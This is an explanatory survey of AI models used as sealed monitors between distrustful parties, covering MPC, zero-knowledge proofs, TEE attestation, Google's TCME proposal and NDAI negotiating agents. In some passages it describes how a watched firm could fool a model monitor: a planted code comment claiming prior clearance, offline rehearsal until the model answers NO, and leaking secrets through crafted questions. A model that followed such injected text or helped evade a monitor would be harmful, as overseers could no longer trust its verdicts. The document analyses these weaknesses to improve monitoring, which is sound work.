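# AI systems as monitors of information sharing between parties that distrust each other

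## Why parties that distrust each other need a monitor to share information

An AI monitor is an AI system that examines private material or conduct and reports whether an agreed condition holds. The watched party is the one whose data or conduct the monitor examines. The relying party acts on the monitor's verdict without seeing the material behind it. Since 2025, researchers have proposed such monitors for auditing companies, supervising the customers of AI developers and checking agreements between states, and a few have built prototypes. The idea builds on about forty years of work in cryptography and secure hardware, and is easiest to understand by starting with what those older tools cannot do.

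Suppose a regulator needs to find out whether a firm stores its users' passwords safely. The accepted practice, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin, is to hash them, which means running each password through a one-way function and keeping only the scrambled result. A thief or dishonest employee who gets into the database then cannot simply read the passwords. The firm says it does this, but the evidence is in its source code, which it will not hand over. It fears that the code will reach a competitor, that someone will find an unrelated security hole in it, or that the regulator will read on into matters nobody had complained about. The regulator fears that the firm's assurance is false, or that the firm will hand over a tidy copy of the code while running a different version on its servers.

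In September 2024 the Irish Data Protection Commission (2024) fined Meta's Irish company €91 million over users' passwords that had been stored in readable form on its internal systems. The Commission had learned of the problem from Meta itself, a month before opening its inquiry in April 2019. If Meta had not reported it, it is not obvious how the Commission would have found out.

### Copying and bundling

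*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke et al., 2020) names the two problems behind this kind of standoff. The copy problem is that whoever receives information also gains control over how it is used. A court may punish misuse later, but nothing technical prevents it. The bundling problem is that the fact one side wants usually comes attached to facts the other side would rather keep private. A doorman who checks a driver's licence for the holder's age also sees their name and address. Cutting out the date of birth and showing only that would hide the rest, but it wouldn't convince the doorman, because he needs the photograph to tie the date to the person at the door.

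Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a firm hashes every password. The firm could share only the twenty lines of source code that do the hashing, but those lines would prove little, because only the surrounding code shows whether every password passes through them. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) adds an edit problem, in which the holder can alter information before passing it on and the recipient cannot tell.

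The traditional solution is a trusted third party, an intermediary that all sides rely on to handle their secrets honestly. For example, an outside auditor reads the code under a confidentiality agreement and sends the regulator one sentence. This can solve the copying, bundling and editing problems at once. But the auditor now knows more than the regulator ever would have, so someone has to oversee the auditor. Trask et al. and Bluemke et al. both call this the recursive oversight problem.

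A contract only partly protects a firm against leaks by its auditor. The firm can sue only if it learns of a leak and can trace it, and copied information is often hard to trace. A contract also cannot make human inspectors forget what they have seen. An engineer who spends a week inside a firm's codebase leaves with a fair idea of how it works, and may draw on that knowledge when advising a competitor two years later without meaning to break any promise. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, contrasts people, such as inspectors of nuclear weapons systems, who take in whatever is around them and can recall it afterwards, with software, which all sides can read beforehand to satisfy themselves that it keeps and sends nothing beyond the result.

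### Computing on secrets

Cryptographers had the more ambitious aim of doing without the third party. In *Protocols for Secure Computations* (1982), Yao asked how two millionaires could find out which of them is richer without learning anything else about each other's wealth. Say Alice has *i* million and Bob has *j* million, both whole numbers from 1 to 10. Alice publishes a scrambling function *E* that anyone can apply but only she can reverse. The protocol then runs as follows.

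1. Bob picks a large random number *x*, computes *k* = *E*(*x*), and sends Alice the number *k* − *j* + 1.
2. Alice takes the ten consecutive numbers that start with the one she received and reverses *E* on each. The *j*-th of the ten is *k*, so the *j*-th result is Bob's *x*. She cannot tell which one that is, because all ten results look random.
3. She divides each result by a random prime *p* and keeps the remainders, choosing *p* so that no two of them are equal or adjacent. She sends Bob *p* and the ten remainders in order, the first *i* of them unchanged and the others with 1 added.
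4. Bob looks at the *j*-th number. If it equals the remainder of his own *x*, Alice has at least as much as he does. If it does not, he is richer. He tells her which.

If Alice has 6 million and Bob has 4 million, Bob checks the fourth number, finds it unchanged, and knows that Alice has at least 4 million. He does not learn that she has 6 million, because he cannot reverse *E* and so cannot tell which of the other nine numbers she raised. Alice has seen only one number, which fits every possible *j* equally well. Bob could in principle cheat by trying values until one scrambled to a number in Alice's list, so the guarantee holds only if his computing power is limited.

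This is the simplest case of secure multi-party computation (MPC), cryptography that lets several parties compute a joint result while revealing nothing else about their inputs. The modern definition of security compares a protocol with an imaginary trusted third party, which *Secure Multiparty Computation* (Lindell, 2021) describes as an incorruptible outsider who collects everyone's inputs, does the calculation and hands back the answers. A protocol is secure if no attacker can do more harm in the real exchange than in the imaginary one. Theorists have proved that such protocols exist for any function, and in 2017 the Boston Women's Workforce Council used MPC to compute pay statistics for 166,705 employees of 114 companies.

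General protocols require a lot of communication because they first rewrite the function as a circuit, a fixed network of elementary operations such as additions and multiplications. In a common design, each party hides its input as the value at zero of a random curve and gives every participant one point on that curve. A few points reveal nothing about the input, but enough of them determine the curve. Participants can add two hidden numbers by each adding their own points, but they have to exchange messages for every multiplication in the circuit. Yao had already shown that the traffic need not grow faster than the size of the circuit, but that for some functions it must grow exponentially with the length of the inputs.

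Lindell points out two further limits that users often misunderstand. MPC does not stop anyone from lying about an input. A person comparing salaries with a colleague can enter the largest figure allowed and appear to earn more. MPC also does not hide what the answer itself reveals. If two people securely compute their average salary, each can work out what the other earns.

Zero-knowledge proofs fit the regulator's case better, because only one side has a secret in that case. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, defined them as proofs that convey nothing beyond the correctness of the statement. Their example is a network of points with a route that visits every point exactly once and returns to the start. Showing the route proves that one exists, but the other side then learns the route too.

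In the textbook protocol for this example, the prover relabels the points at random and cryptographically seals each connection in the relabelled network separately. The other side then asks the prover either to unseal everything and show the relabelling, or to unseal only the connections along the route. A prover who knows a route can meet either request. One who is bluffing can prepare for only one of them and fails half the time, so the chance of passing twenty rounds is about one in a million. Neither answer on its own reveals the route.

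Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, then showed that, provided secure encryption exists, every statement in the class NP has a zero-knowledge proof. NP is roughly the class of statements whose proofs a computer can check quickly. That class is enormous, but it doesn't quite cover what the regulator needs to know. The firm could prove in zero knowledge that a certain file contains a call to a certain hashing function. To prove that it stores passwords safely, it would first need someone to write down everything that counts as unsafe, as an exact condition on the text of a program.

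### Trusted hardware and attestation

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated part of a computer whose contents the computer's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter, so its users have to trust the chip. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes the core mechanism, an encryption engine that scrambles data before they go into memory and unscrambles them only when the computation needs them. This protects the data even from an attacker who has taken over the operating system. The hardware also disables the debugging tools that an operator could use to watch or steer the program, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic.

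The isolation of a trusted execution environment (TEE) is of little use to a remote regulator who cannot tell which program is running inside it. Attestation gives the regulator a hardware-signed statement of exactly which program that is.

1. As the machine starts, the hardware measures what it loads, from the boot process and the operating system up to the program itself. Measuring means hashing, the same kind of one-way operation that protects passwords. The result is a short fingerprint, and any change to the program changes it.
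2. The remote party sends a nonce, a random number it has just made up for this one request.
3. The chip signs the fingerprint and the nonce together, using a secret key that the hardware protects. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write the signed statement as σ = Sign<sub>sk</sub>(Hash(Code), nonce), where *sk* is the secret key.
4. The remote party checks the signature with the matching public key. It confirms that the nonce is its own, so that nobody can pass off an old statement as new, and compares the fingerprint with that of the program it had agreed to.
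5. Only after that does it let the TEE have the data. It can send them encrypted and instruct a key service to release the decryption key to nothing except an environment that passes the check.

All of this assumes that the manufacturer is honest and that nobody has extracted the signing key. Companies already rent such hardware from the large cloud providers. Harack thinks it is probably good enough to protect commercial secrets, but not to protect state secrets from a great power determined to break in.

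Even with perfect hardware, though, attestation proves less than the regulator needs to know. A valid signature shows that a particular program ran, but the fingerprint is useful only to someone who knows what that program does. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that the owner of secret code can prove that something ran correctly, but cannot use attestation alone to show that the code has any given property without revealing the code. If the firm moved its whole login service into a TEE, the regulator would receive a valid signature over a program it had never read.

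### Judging what code means

Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, calls this shortfall a semantic gap. Proofs and attestation verify exact statements, but what people want to know about code is often partly subjective and too loosely defined to turn into a circuit. To answer the password question, a competent reviewer would check whether the sign-up, login and password-reset pages all hash what they receive. They would also look for an error log that records the form before hashing, or an old script that left a readable copy in a backup. Every firm names and arranges these things differently. An automatic scanner is worth running because it can catch known bad patterns, but nobody can list in advance all the ways a firm might mishandle passwords.

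A language model can at least attempt the reviewer's job. It accepts the question in ordinary words and the evidence in whatever form the firm keeps it, so nobody has to define "safely" as a mathematical function first. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google, builds on this ability and proposes that a model could itself serve as the trusted third party.

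Running the model inside MPC or a similar scheme could keep the mathematical guarantees, but it is currently too slow. Duddu and He cite reported times of hundreds of seconds per token (a word or piece of a word) for cryptographic methods. Even at a hundred seconds per token, a thousand tokens of reasoning would take more than a day, and a serious code review needs far more than a thousand tokens. Most designs therefore run the model in a TEE and rely on it to make the judgements. Both sides can use the attestation to check which model ran, and which instructions it was given if the hardware measures them.

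The survey describes how this could close the gap that attestation leaves. A model in a TEE reads the firm's secret code and issues a signed finding that identifies the program by its fingerprint. The firm's servers later attest to the fingerprint of the program they are running, and the regulator checks that the two match without seeing the code. The complete chain is still only a proposal, but parts of it exist. Rowstron has built and tested the auditing step with an emulated TEE, and Duddu and He have built a proof of concept for private questions about documents and databases.

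In exchange, the parties give up the mathematical proof that comes with an MPC protocol and rely, at best, on a model's good record on similar questions. Harack's point about inspecting software in advance is also somewhat weaker here. Both sides can examine an open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download, inspect and run, and confirm that it is the one they agreed on. But neither can tell from the parameters what the model will conclude about a codebase that is new to it.

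### Four ways a monitor can fail

Suppose the regulator and the firm go ahead and have a language model in a TEE read the firm's code. The most obvious danger is a wrong verdict. The model might flag a test file full of made-up passwords when nothing is wrong (a false positive), or overlook the error log and miss the violation (a false negative). The firm can also try to cause a false negative through prompt injection, which means planting text in the material a model reads to change what the model does. A crude attempt would be a code comment saying that auditors have already cleared the module.

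Even a monitor that answers correctly can leak sensitive information. A TEE keeps outsiders from reading its memory, but it delivers whatever the program inside sends out, and Duddu and He warn that a model can repeat or paraphrase the sensitive material in its answers. Restricting the answers helps a great deal. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so twenty of them carry at most twenty bits, far too few to reconstruct a codebase. This ceiling, called a leakage bound, limits how much information gets out but not how valuable it is. A very short answer can still reveal exactly what someone wanted to hide, as when Lindell's two colleagues learn their average salary and each can work out what the other earns.

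A leakage bound also doesn't protect against a monitor whose scope is wider than agreed. If the firm consented to a question about passwords but the model's instructions cover any breach of the law, the reply may still be a single bit, but it answers a question the firm never accepted. The usual safeguard is a plan, signed by both parties before the monitor runs, that specifies the inputs, the steps and the permitted outputs. Attestation can then show that nobody swapped the instructions afterwards, but not that both sides understood a loosely worded instruction in the same way when they signed it.

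Cryptography and hardware do least about incomplete evidence. A monitor needs to see all the relevant evidence, a condition called completeness. A firm that picks the files can defeat the check without tampering with anything, much as a party to an MPC protocol can enter a false salary and then follow every rule. A fingerprint establishes which files the model read, but not whether the firm left any out. Meta, for example, had readable passwords on its internal systems. If they were outside the code that handles logins, a monitor that received only the login code would have correctly answered that this code hashes every password.

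## A language model as the trusted third party: Google's 2025 proposal

In January 2025 Shumailov and colleagues, seven researchers at Google and Google DeepMind, proposed using a language model as the incorruptible third party that cryptographers measure MPC protocols against. In their scheme, the Trusted Capable Model Environment (TCME), each party sends its secret into a sealed environment, a model inside computes the answer, and only the answer comes out. They argued for the idea and sketched how to build such an environment, but did not build one. Their only experiment used a much simpler task than the ones they had in mind, and it went badly.

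### What the parties agree on

The formal setting comes from MPC. Parties *P*<sub>1</sub> to *P*<sub>n</sub> hold private data *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>n</sub> and want to learn *y* = *F*(*x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>n</sub>), where *F* is a function they have agreed on beforehand. The answer has to be correct, and no party may learn anything else about an honest party's data. MPC achieves this through messages between the parties. In a TCME, the parties hand their data to the environment, where a model *M* computes *F* accurately enough for the users to accept. So besides *F*, they have to agree on the model, the prompt, the permitted inputs and outputs, and the path information takes from one to the other.

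For Yao's two millionaires, the model could be Google's open-weight Gemma, prompted to say "first" if A is bigger than B and "second" otherwise. Two restrictions help security. The inputs must be 32-bit integers, which, unlike a business plan or a codebase, are too short to contain a sentence instructing the model to say "first". The environment also lets out only the words "first" and "second", so the answer carries at most one bit.

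*F* is also defined less precisely here than in MPC, where it is a circuit and whether *y* is correct is a mathematical question. When the question is in ordinary words, the prompt is the only definition of *F*. The proposal acknowledges that this rules out a full proof of correctness, since nobody can reliably translate such a question into a mathematical function.

### Which parts exist

A TCME needs three properties: it must be stateless, users must be able to verify how information flows through it, and its model must be both trustworthy and capable. The authors say all three can be only partly achieved. They illustrate the full version with an imagined model built directly into a chip. The users X-ray the chip to compare it with the blueprints, keep it in a Faraday cage so that it cannot transmit anything, and cut the power to wipe its memory. They let it answer only with a number from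 1 to 10.

Statelessness means that the model keeps nothing from one run to the next. A model's parameters do not change while it answers questions, so the main risk is that the surrounding system retains data, for example in logs, caches or memory. An operator can reset all of these after each run. According to the proposal, however, the TEEs on Nvidia's H100 and H200 graphics processors had no mechanism to enforce a reset in 2025, and did not protect data in the processor's own memory as a CPU's TEE does. Operators would have to isolate the machine and switch it off and on.

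Researchers have made more progress on the information flow. Duddu and He's 2026 prototype, which combines an H100 with Intel's TEE technology, signs the fingerprints of the model, the private inputs, the prompt and the output together, so a party can check that the output came from that model and those inputs. The signing added less than 0.2% to the running time. But full attestation requires sharing the code and the model, so Shumailov and colleagues conclude that a TCME inside a TEE is limited in practice to open models and open-source software.

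Information can also leak through side channels, which are routes the designers did not intend. *Conditional Recall* (2025) lists demonstrated attacks on TEEs that use cache timing, speculative execution and memory access patterns. Duddu and He's system pads every answer to a fixed length, because an observer could otherwise estimate an answer's length from the time it took. They left attacks on the hardware itself out of scope.

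The capable and trustworthy model is the part of the proposal furthest from existing. Shumailov and colleagues assume that somebody has vetted it for backdoors and shown that it can do the task. Duddu and He's results show why sealing the environment is not enough. They gave three open-weight models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, documents containing secrets and then asked them hostile questions. Without defences, two of the three leaked secrets in every answer. The researchers then retrained the models to resist such questions and added a second model to screen and rewrite the answers. With both defences, at most 3% of answers leaked secrets. That figure counts only secrets that an automatic detector had marked beforehand, so the true rate may be higher.

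Those attackers could write their own questions and read free-text replies. A TCME with a fixed prompt and two permitted answers prevents both, and would probably have stopped most of these leaks without any retraining. If a party could choose the prompt, though, even one-word answers would be dangerous, because the party could ask whether the first letter of a secret name comes before M and then narrow the name down with more questions.

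### Overlapping research and stored data

The paper's first practical example concerns research groups that may be working on the same problem without knowing it. Senior researchers used to settle this by talking to each other, but that has become difficult in a field as large as machine learning. Under the proposal, the groups fix the prompts and constraints in advance and load encrypted descriptions of their projects into a shared TEE. Models inside the TEE discuss whether the projects compete, and stop if they cannot agree. A separate TEE checks that the output is a single yes or no.

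It is hard to see how one could automate this without a language model. One group might be studying whether language models memorise medical records, while another tests ways of extracting patient data from hospital chatbots. A list of keywords would not settle whether they are competitors. A model could give a sensible opinion, but a different model could sensibly reach the opposite conclusion, and the groups would need to agree beforehand on how much overlap is too much.

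A group could also abuse the plan by submitting topics it has no intention of working on, to find out what the other group is doing. If the rival has one project among a thousand possible topics, submitting half of them would reveal, by a "yes" or "no", which half contains it. Ten such runs would identify the project. The plan would therefore have to cap the number of runs, and even then a group could protect its best idea by leaving it off its list.

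Nobody has reported building this example. In the nearest test, Duddu and He gave each party a set of Wikipedia abstracts and asked each of three models which subject categories all the sets shared. With the defences on, the models scored between 0.64 and 0.69, where 1 means naming every shared category and no others. The categories were broad, such as people, places and organisations, so shared research ideas would presumably be harder to identify.

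The second example is the regulator's password check. The two sides agree on a model and hard-code the prompt. The model gets read-only access to the database and to the code describing the system, and can answer only YES or NO. If it answers YES, the environment notifies both sides.

Under the suggested prompt, the model answers YES only if the business stores private user data "in a way that would endanger the customer in case of compromise", which covers much more than passwords. A delivery company, for example, has to keep home addresses in a form its drivers can read, and a thief who got them could endanger some customers. A careful model might therefore answer YES to an ordinary, lawful address book, or it might interpret the parties' intent more narrowly. The notification rule is also ambiguous, because a regulator who hears only about a YES can't tell a clean result from a monitor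 that never ran, unless the monitor also sends a signed NO.

### When cryptography is still the better choice

The authors compare a TCME with MPC using two companies that want to know how many customer age ranges they both target. With five ranges, each company writes down five bits, so that [1, 1, 0, 0, 0] means it targets the first two. The circuit needs one AND gate for each range and an adder to count the matches. The companies can run it as a garbled circuit:

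1. The first company encrypts the table of possible inputs and outputs for every gate, and sends the result along with its own encrypted bits.
2. The second company needs a key for each of its own bits. It gets them by oblivious transfer, a protocol that lets it collect the right keys without revealing which ones it took.
3. It works through the encrypted gates and ends up with an encrypted count.
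4. The first company supplies the key that decrypts the count.

A model could do this too, but a circuit that small takes little compute and gives an exact answer. According to the paper, the balance shifts toward the model as the companies add finer age ranges and more attributes, because the circuit grows while the compute needed to query a model stays roughly constant. Growth alone seems a weak reason to switch, since the larger circuit still only counts matches. The semantic gap is a stronger reason, because for some questions the only circuit that would work is one that runs the language model itself.

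| | MPC | Zero-knowledge proof | TCME |
|---|---|---|---|
| What users must trust | Mathematical assumptions, and in some protocols that participants do not collude | Mathematical assumptions behind the proof system | The model's ability, the sealed environment and, if it uses a TEE, the chip's manufacturer |
| Computing cost | Grows with the circuit | Grows with the circuit | One run of the model over the inputs |
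| Communication | Can be smaller than the inputs | Can be constant, with a single message | Grows with the inputs, which travel once |
| Suitable questions | Exact functions of several parties' secrets | Exact statements about one party's secret | Loosely worded questions about unstructured material |

Cryptographic methods need minutes per token to answer those loosely worded questions, whereas running a model inside a TEE adds less than 7% overhead in benchmarks that Duddu and He cite.

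The table leaves out a short program running in a TEE, which is often better than all three options it lists. The cryptographer Schneier called the paper fascinating in a March 2025 blog post, *AIs as Trusted Third Parties*, and the first commenter asked why the two sides should not simply agree on a trivial program that compares their incomes and forgets them. The commenter is right about the millionaires and the age ranges, because such a program is exact and fast, and both sides can read it. But no such program can judge which of two business plans is the riskier investment, which is one of Schneier's own examples.

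### Checking a thousand colourings

Shumailov and colleagues tested what a model could do in 2025 with a classic problem from the study of zero-knowledge proofs. A three-colouring of a graph gives each node one of three colours so that no two connected nodes match. Someone who knows a valid colouring wants to convince someone else of this without showing it. In a TCME, the model would check the colouring and output only whether it is valid.

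The researchers generated a thousand random graphs with 5 to 25 nodes, connecting each pair of nodes with a probability of 0.1. Even the largest graphs had only about 30 connections on average. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small and fast model of the time, each graph as a table of connections together with a colouring, and told it to answer YES if the colouring was correct and NO otherwise. Of the colourings it accepted, 83% were valid (its precision), but it accepted only 14% of all the valid colourings (its recall). Overall, 35% of its answers were right.

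The model would therefore have failed 86 of every 100 people with a valid colouring. The three percentages also imply that about 73% of the colourings were valid, so a program that always printed YES would have beaten the model by a wide margin. Around 72% of the colourings the model rejected were valid, nearly the same share as in the whole set, so a NO was almost no evidence that a colouring was invalid.

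The set-up may have made the model look worse than it was. The prompt forbade code and asked for the verdict alone, so the model had no room to work through the connections. The prompt also described the colours as 1 to 3 but gave an example that used 0, 1 and 2. Taken literally, the description would justify rejecting any colouring that contained a 0. Nobody knows whether this affected the score, but two parties could sign a prompt with this kind of mistake without noticing it.

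Models from that period also had a more basic weakness. *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (2023) reports that GPT-4 accepted almost no colourings. It typically identified two nodes of the same colour as connected when they were not.

Shumailov and colleagues noticed that the model wrote correct code for checking a colouring more often than it checked one correctly itself, though they give no figure. They suggest combining models with ordinary programs and cryptography. If the parties read the checking program before entering any secrets, they no longer need to trust the model that wrote it. But this works only for questions precise enough to be written as a program, and a model was least necessary for those.

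### What later models can do

Small colouring problems soon stopped being difficult for the best models. Four months after the Google paper, *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features* (Heyman and Zylberberg, 2025) tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The models had to find a four-colouring of an eight-node graph or declare that none existed, which is harder than checking a proposed colouring. At their highest reasoning settings, o3-mini and Grok 3 Mini made no mistakes in 2,500 attempts each when the problem was stated in mathematical language. Weaker models still invented connections. DeepSeek-R1 wrongly declared 39 graphs impossible to colour, and 33 of those answers would have been correct if the connections it invented had existed.

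Running code helps a great deal on larger puzzles. *MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 39 kinds of combinatorial problem, including colouring. GPT-5.5 solved 66.9% without tools and 80.9% when it could write and run Python. Claude 4.6 Sonnet went from 18.5% to 70.5%.

Writing a good checker is harder when the task is messier. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, had 19 models write programs to judge whether an AI agent had completed a task, such as making a booking or fixing a software bug. GPT-6-astra did best in the common set-up, where its programs accepted an average of 67.4% of valid solutions and rejected 94.6% of invalid ones. That is about 33 wrongful rejections per 100, compared with 86 for Gemini 1.5 Flash, although the two models' tasks are too different for a strict comparison. All 19 models were worse at accepting valid solutions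 than at rejecting invalid ones. On software fixes, the average model's programs accepted only 40.2% of valid solutions.

Most of the wrongful rejections that Yin and colleagues analysed came from programs that rejected everything. One program's list of permitted tools left out a harmless look-up, so it rejected all nine valid solutions. The parties can easily catch this kind of failure before a monitor sees any real secrets by giving it a made-up case that plainly complies and checking whether it passes.

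Models make a different error on long documents. In *GraphNIAH*, Tran and Saparov (2026) gave models around 200,000 tokens of text containing descriptions of scientific papers and asked whether a chain of citations connected two of them. When the chain was 16 papers or longer, both GPT-5.6 models they tested answered NO almost every time, whether or not that was correct. Gemini 3.8 Flash did much better, with 83–87% accuracy across yes-or-no, multiple-choice and counting questions on chains of up to 16 papers, but its accuracy fell to 59% at 32. In a separate test, the smaller GPT-5.6 model chose the right paper from a list 68% of the time, but only 14% of the time when the list also included "none of these". The model seems to have stopped searching early because a negative answer was available.

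This matters for the audit because the two kinds of error have opposite effects there. In the colouring test, inventing a fault and defaulting to NO both lead to a rejection. The audit prompt asks for a YES when data are in danger, so a model that invents faults would accuse innocent firms, while one that defaults to NO would clear guilty ones. Checking whether a password typed into a sign-up page ends up in a log file also means following a long chain of links. Code differs from a citation network, but a regulator should see a monitor find violations planted at the end of such chains before giving much weight to a NO.

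Results on colouring may also overstate how well a model would monitor a firm. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared 37 models in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* and found that checking improved results more on logic and mathematics than on factual or specialist questions, where checking an answer takes about as much knowledge as producing one. Judging whether a firm's storage endangers its customers seems closer to the specialist questions. Models were also more likely to accept wrong answers that resembled their own, which could be a problem if a model from the monitor's family wrote the firm's code.

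### One trusted party in place of another

Shumailov and colleagues concede in a footnote that a TCME replaces one trusted party with another, but argue that it needs a weaker kind of trust. Its users depend on the model's abilities and on the limits around it, namely its fixed information flow and its lack of memory, whereas people who confide in a human intermediary depend on that person's honesty.

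This answers the secrecy concern well. A model that keeps nothing cannot advise a competitor two years later, and if only YES and NO can leave the environment, even a badly behaved model can reveal very little. The parties can verify much of this, but they still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and perhaps the host. The paper suggests that a neutral organisation could run the model, chosen because everyone trusts it to be fair. That comes close to bringing back the original intermediary, although attestation limits what the host could do undetected.

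The reply is much weaker on correctness. Limiting the output to one bit doesn't make that bit correct, and the parties can judge the model's accuracy only from test results. Human auditors also make mistakes, but a client can ask them to explain a finding and sue them for negligence.

Schneier sees two advantages over a human intermediary: people can audit an AI's processing, and they can delete the AI afterwards along with whatever it learned. Someone with the input can rerun the model and inspect its reasoning step by step, but the input is the secret, and the written reasoning will probably quote from it. The firm can therefore audit the monitor, but the regulator, who most needs to check whether a NO was justified, has to find a further intermediary. Another reader of the blog asked how anyone would know that the deletion had happened. Attestation can show that the program includes a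 step that erases the data, but it cannot rule out that someone copied the data first by attacking the hardware.

Schneier also points out that both sides can test the model in their own labs as often as they like. This is an advantage over a human auditor, but it also lets the monitored party rehearse. A dishonest firm with the same model and prompt can reword its comments and rearrange its code until the model answers NO, then submit the code for the official run. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that open models make it easier to prepare misleading inputs offline, but attestation works best with open models. Keeping the exact prompt secret until the run would make rehearsal harder, but then the firm could not agree to the prompt beforehand.

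## Negotiating over a secret: agents that disclose only if a deal is reached

In the password audit, the regulator wanted only one fact about the firm's code. An inventor selling an idea has a harder problem because the secret is the product. Buyers won't pay before they have seen it, and once they have seen it they no longer need to pay. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes that each side send an AI agent into a shared TEE, which releases the secret only if the agents agree on a price. The name combines AI with NDA, for non-disclosure agreement. The paper's argument is a mathematical model, and later experiments suggest that language models do not yet behave as that model assumes.

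### The disclosure paradox

The economist Kenneth Arrow observed in 1962 that a buyer can't tell what information is worth without inspecting it, but inspecting it means acquiring it. Stephenson and colleagues give the example of John Harrison, the English clockmaker whose marine chronometer let sailors work out their longitude. Once he had shown it to the officials in charge of the reward, he had little left to bargain with. By their account, he waited forty years for his money and got it only when King George III stepped in.

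Keeping the information secret doesn't solve the problem. If buyers can't tell good information from bad, they offer an average price, and the owners of the best information leave the market. The average then falls, and *Conditional Recall* describes how this can repeat until only worthless information is for sale.

Patents and non-disclosure agreements help somewhat. A patent protects an invention but also publishes it, so competitors can design around it. A non-disclosure agreement is as hard to enforce as an auditor's promise of confidentiality. Dushnitsky and Shaver (2009), cited by Stephenson and colleagues, studied 1,600 start-ups seeking funding and concluded that many partnerships never formed, possibly because founders feared imitation.

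Unlike a human buyer, a software agent can erase what it has read. *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated market built on this idea, the Information Bazaar. The market sold individually priced passages from 725 research papers. Buyers' agents, each with a question to answer and a limited budget, could read a passage in full before deciding whether to buy it. The software erased whatever they did not buy.

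Inspecting the text improved the agents' choices. In one test, they chose among three passages, one of which definitely answered the question. GPT-4 and Llama 2 bought only that passage about 17 and 18 percentage points more often when they could read the text than when they saw only titles. For GPT-3.5, the difference was about 5 points. Answers also improved, although GPT-4 was the judge. But forgetting was a rule of the simulation, so no real vendor had to trust that the agents would forget.

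### How an NDAI agreement works

The NDAI model replaces that rule with a TEE. An invention is worth *v*, between 0 and 1, if the buyer invests in it. Only the seller knows *v*. Without the buyer, the seller could realise a fraction *a* of *v*.

Without protection, the buyer can take whatever the seller reveals and pay nothing. The seller foresees this and reveals nothing, so the seller gets *av* and the buyer gets 0. Economists call this a hold-up problem. The proposed mechanism has five steps.

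1. The seller learns the invention's value. The buyer knows only the range of possible values.
2. Each side decides whether to hand the negotiation to an agent inside the TEE, whose program both can check by attestation. If either refuses, they return to the unprotected outcome.
3. The buyer gives its agent a maximum budget. The seller gives its agent as much of the invention as the TEE can safely protect.
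4. The seller's agent shows the invention to the buyer's agent, and they bargain. The buyer's agent offers a price or leaves. The seller's agent then checks the price and accepts it or leaves.
5. If both accept, the TEE releases the invention to the buyer and the payment to the seller together. If either leaves, or time runs out, it deletes the session.

The agents set the price using the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of what each side gains from the deal. If the price is *s*, the seller gains *s* − *av* and the buyer gains *v* − *s*. The product is largest when *s* is halfway between *av* and *v*, so the seller receives (1 + *a*)*v*/2 and the buyer keeps (1 − *a*)*v*/2.

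Suppose an invention is worth 0.8 and its inventor could realise half of that alone. Without protection, the inventor gets 0.4 and the buyer gets nothing. With protection, the inventor's share is (1 + 0.5)/2, or 75%, so the inventor gets 0.6 and the buyer gets 0.2. The two split the extra 0.4 created by the deal equally.

This result depends on both agents knowing *a*, which is harder to inspect than the invention. A seller who convinces the buyer's agent that *a* is 0.8 raises the price from 0.6 to 0.72, and the TEE cannot verify what the seller would have achieved alone. Stephenson and colleagues acknowledge that the buyer might also use a deliberately low budget as a threat. With a budget of 0.45, the buyer in the example could offer slightly more than the seller's fallback of 0.4 and keep 0.35 instead of 0.2. They suggest that sellers could respond by revealing less or by insisting on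 seeing the budget beforehand.

A zero-knowledge proof would let the seller prove selected properties of the invention without revealing it, but the buyer would have to know which properties to ask about. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a buyer who receives proof that a product can lift 10,000 pounds on very little fuel, assumes it is a forklift, and discovers they bought an elephant. An agent that sees the whole product would not make this mistake. Proving a property can also reveal too much, since competitors may benefit just from learning that something is possible.

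The protection ends with the sale. The buyer then has a copy, and only a contract or a patent limits what happens to it.

### How valuable a secret the hardware can protect

The companies that run the TEEs might steal the invention themselves. To make this harder, the model divides the secret among several providers so that any *k* of them can reconstruct it but fewer cannot. Suppose *k* providers conspire and share the proceeds equally. Each gains *v*/*k* if nobody notices and pays a penalty *C* if someone does. With *q* as the chance of detection, conspiring does not pay as long as

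(1 − *q*)*v*/*k* ≤ *qC*.

If each provider's breach has an independent chance *p* of coming to light, all *k* escape notice with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, so *q* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. Putting this into the inequality and solving for *v* gives the largest value that is safe:

*v* ≤ *k*(1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>)*C*/(1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

For *p* = 0.1 and a single provider, the limit is 0.1*C*/0.9, or about 0.11*C*. For three providers, *q* is 0.271 and the limit is 3 × 0.271*C*/0.729, or about 1.12*C*. Requiring three conspirators instead of one therefore protects a secret ten times as valuable.

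The main text of *NDAI* gives this final formula, but the line before it uses *p*<sup>*k*</sup> for the chance of detection, apparently a misprint. That is the chance that all *k* breaches are detected, when detecting one would be enough to expose the conspiracy. Taken literally, it would put the limit for three providers at only 0.003*C*, so adding providers would make the secret less safe. The appendix defines the chance of detection correctly but then substitutes it where the chance of escaping detection belongs, though its final formula is right.

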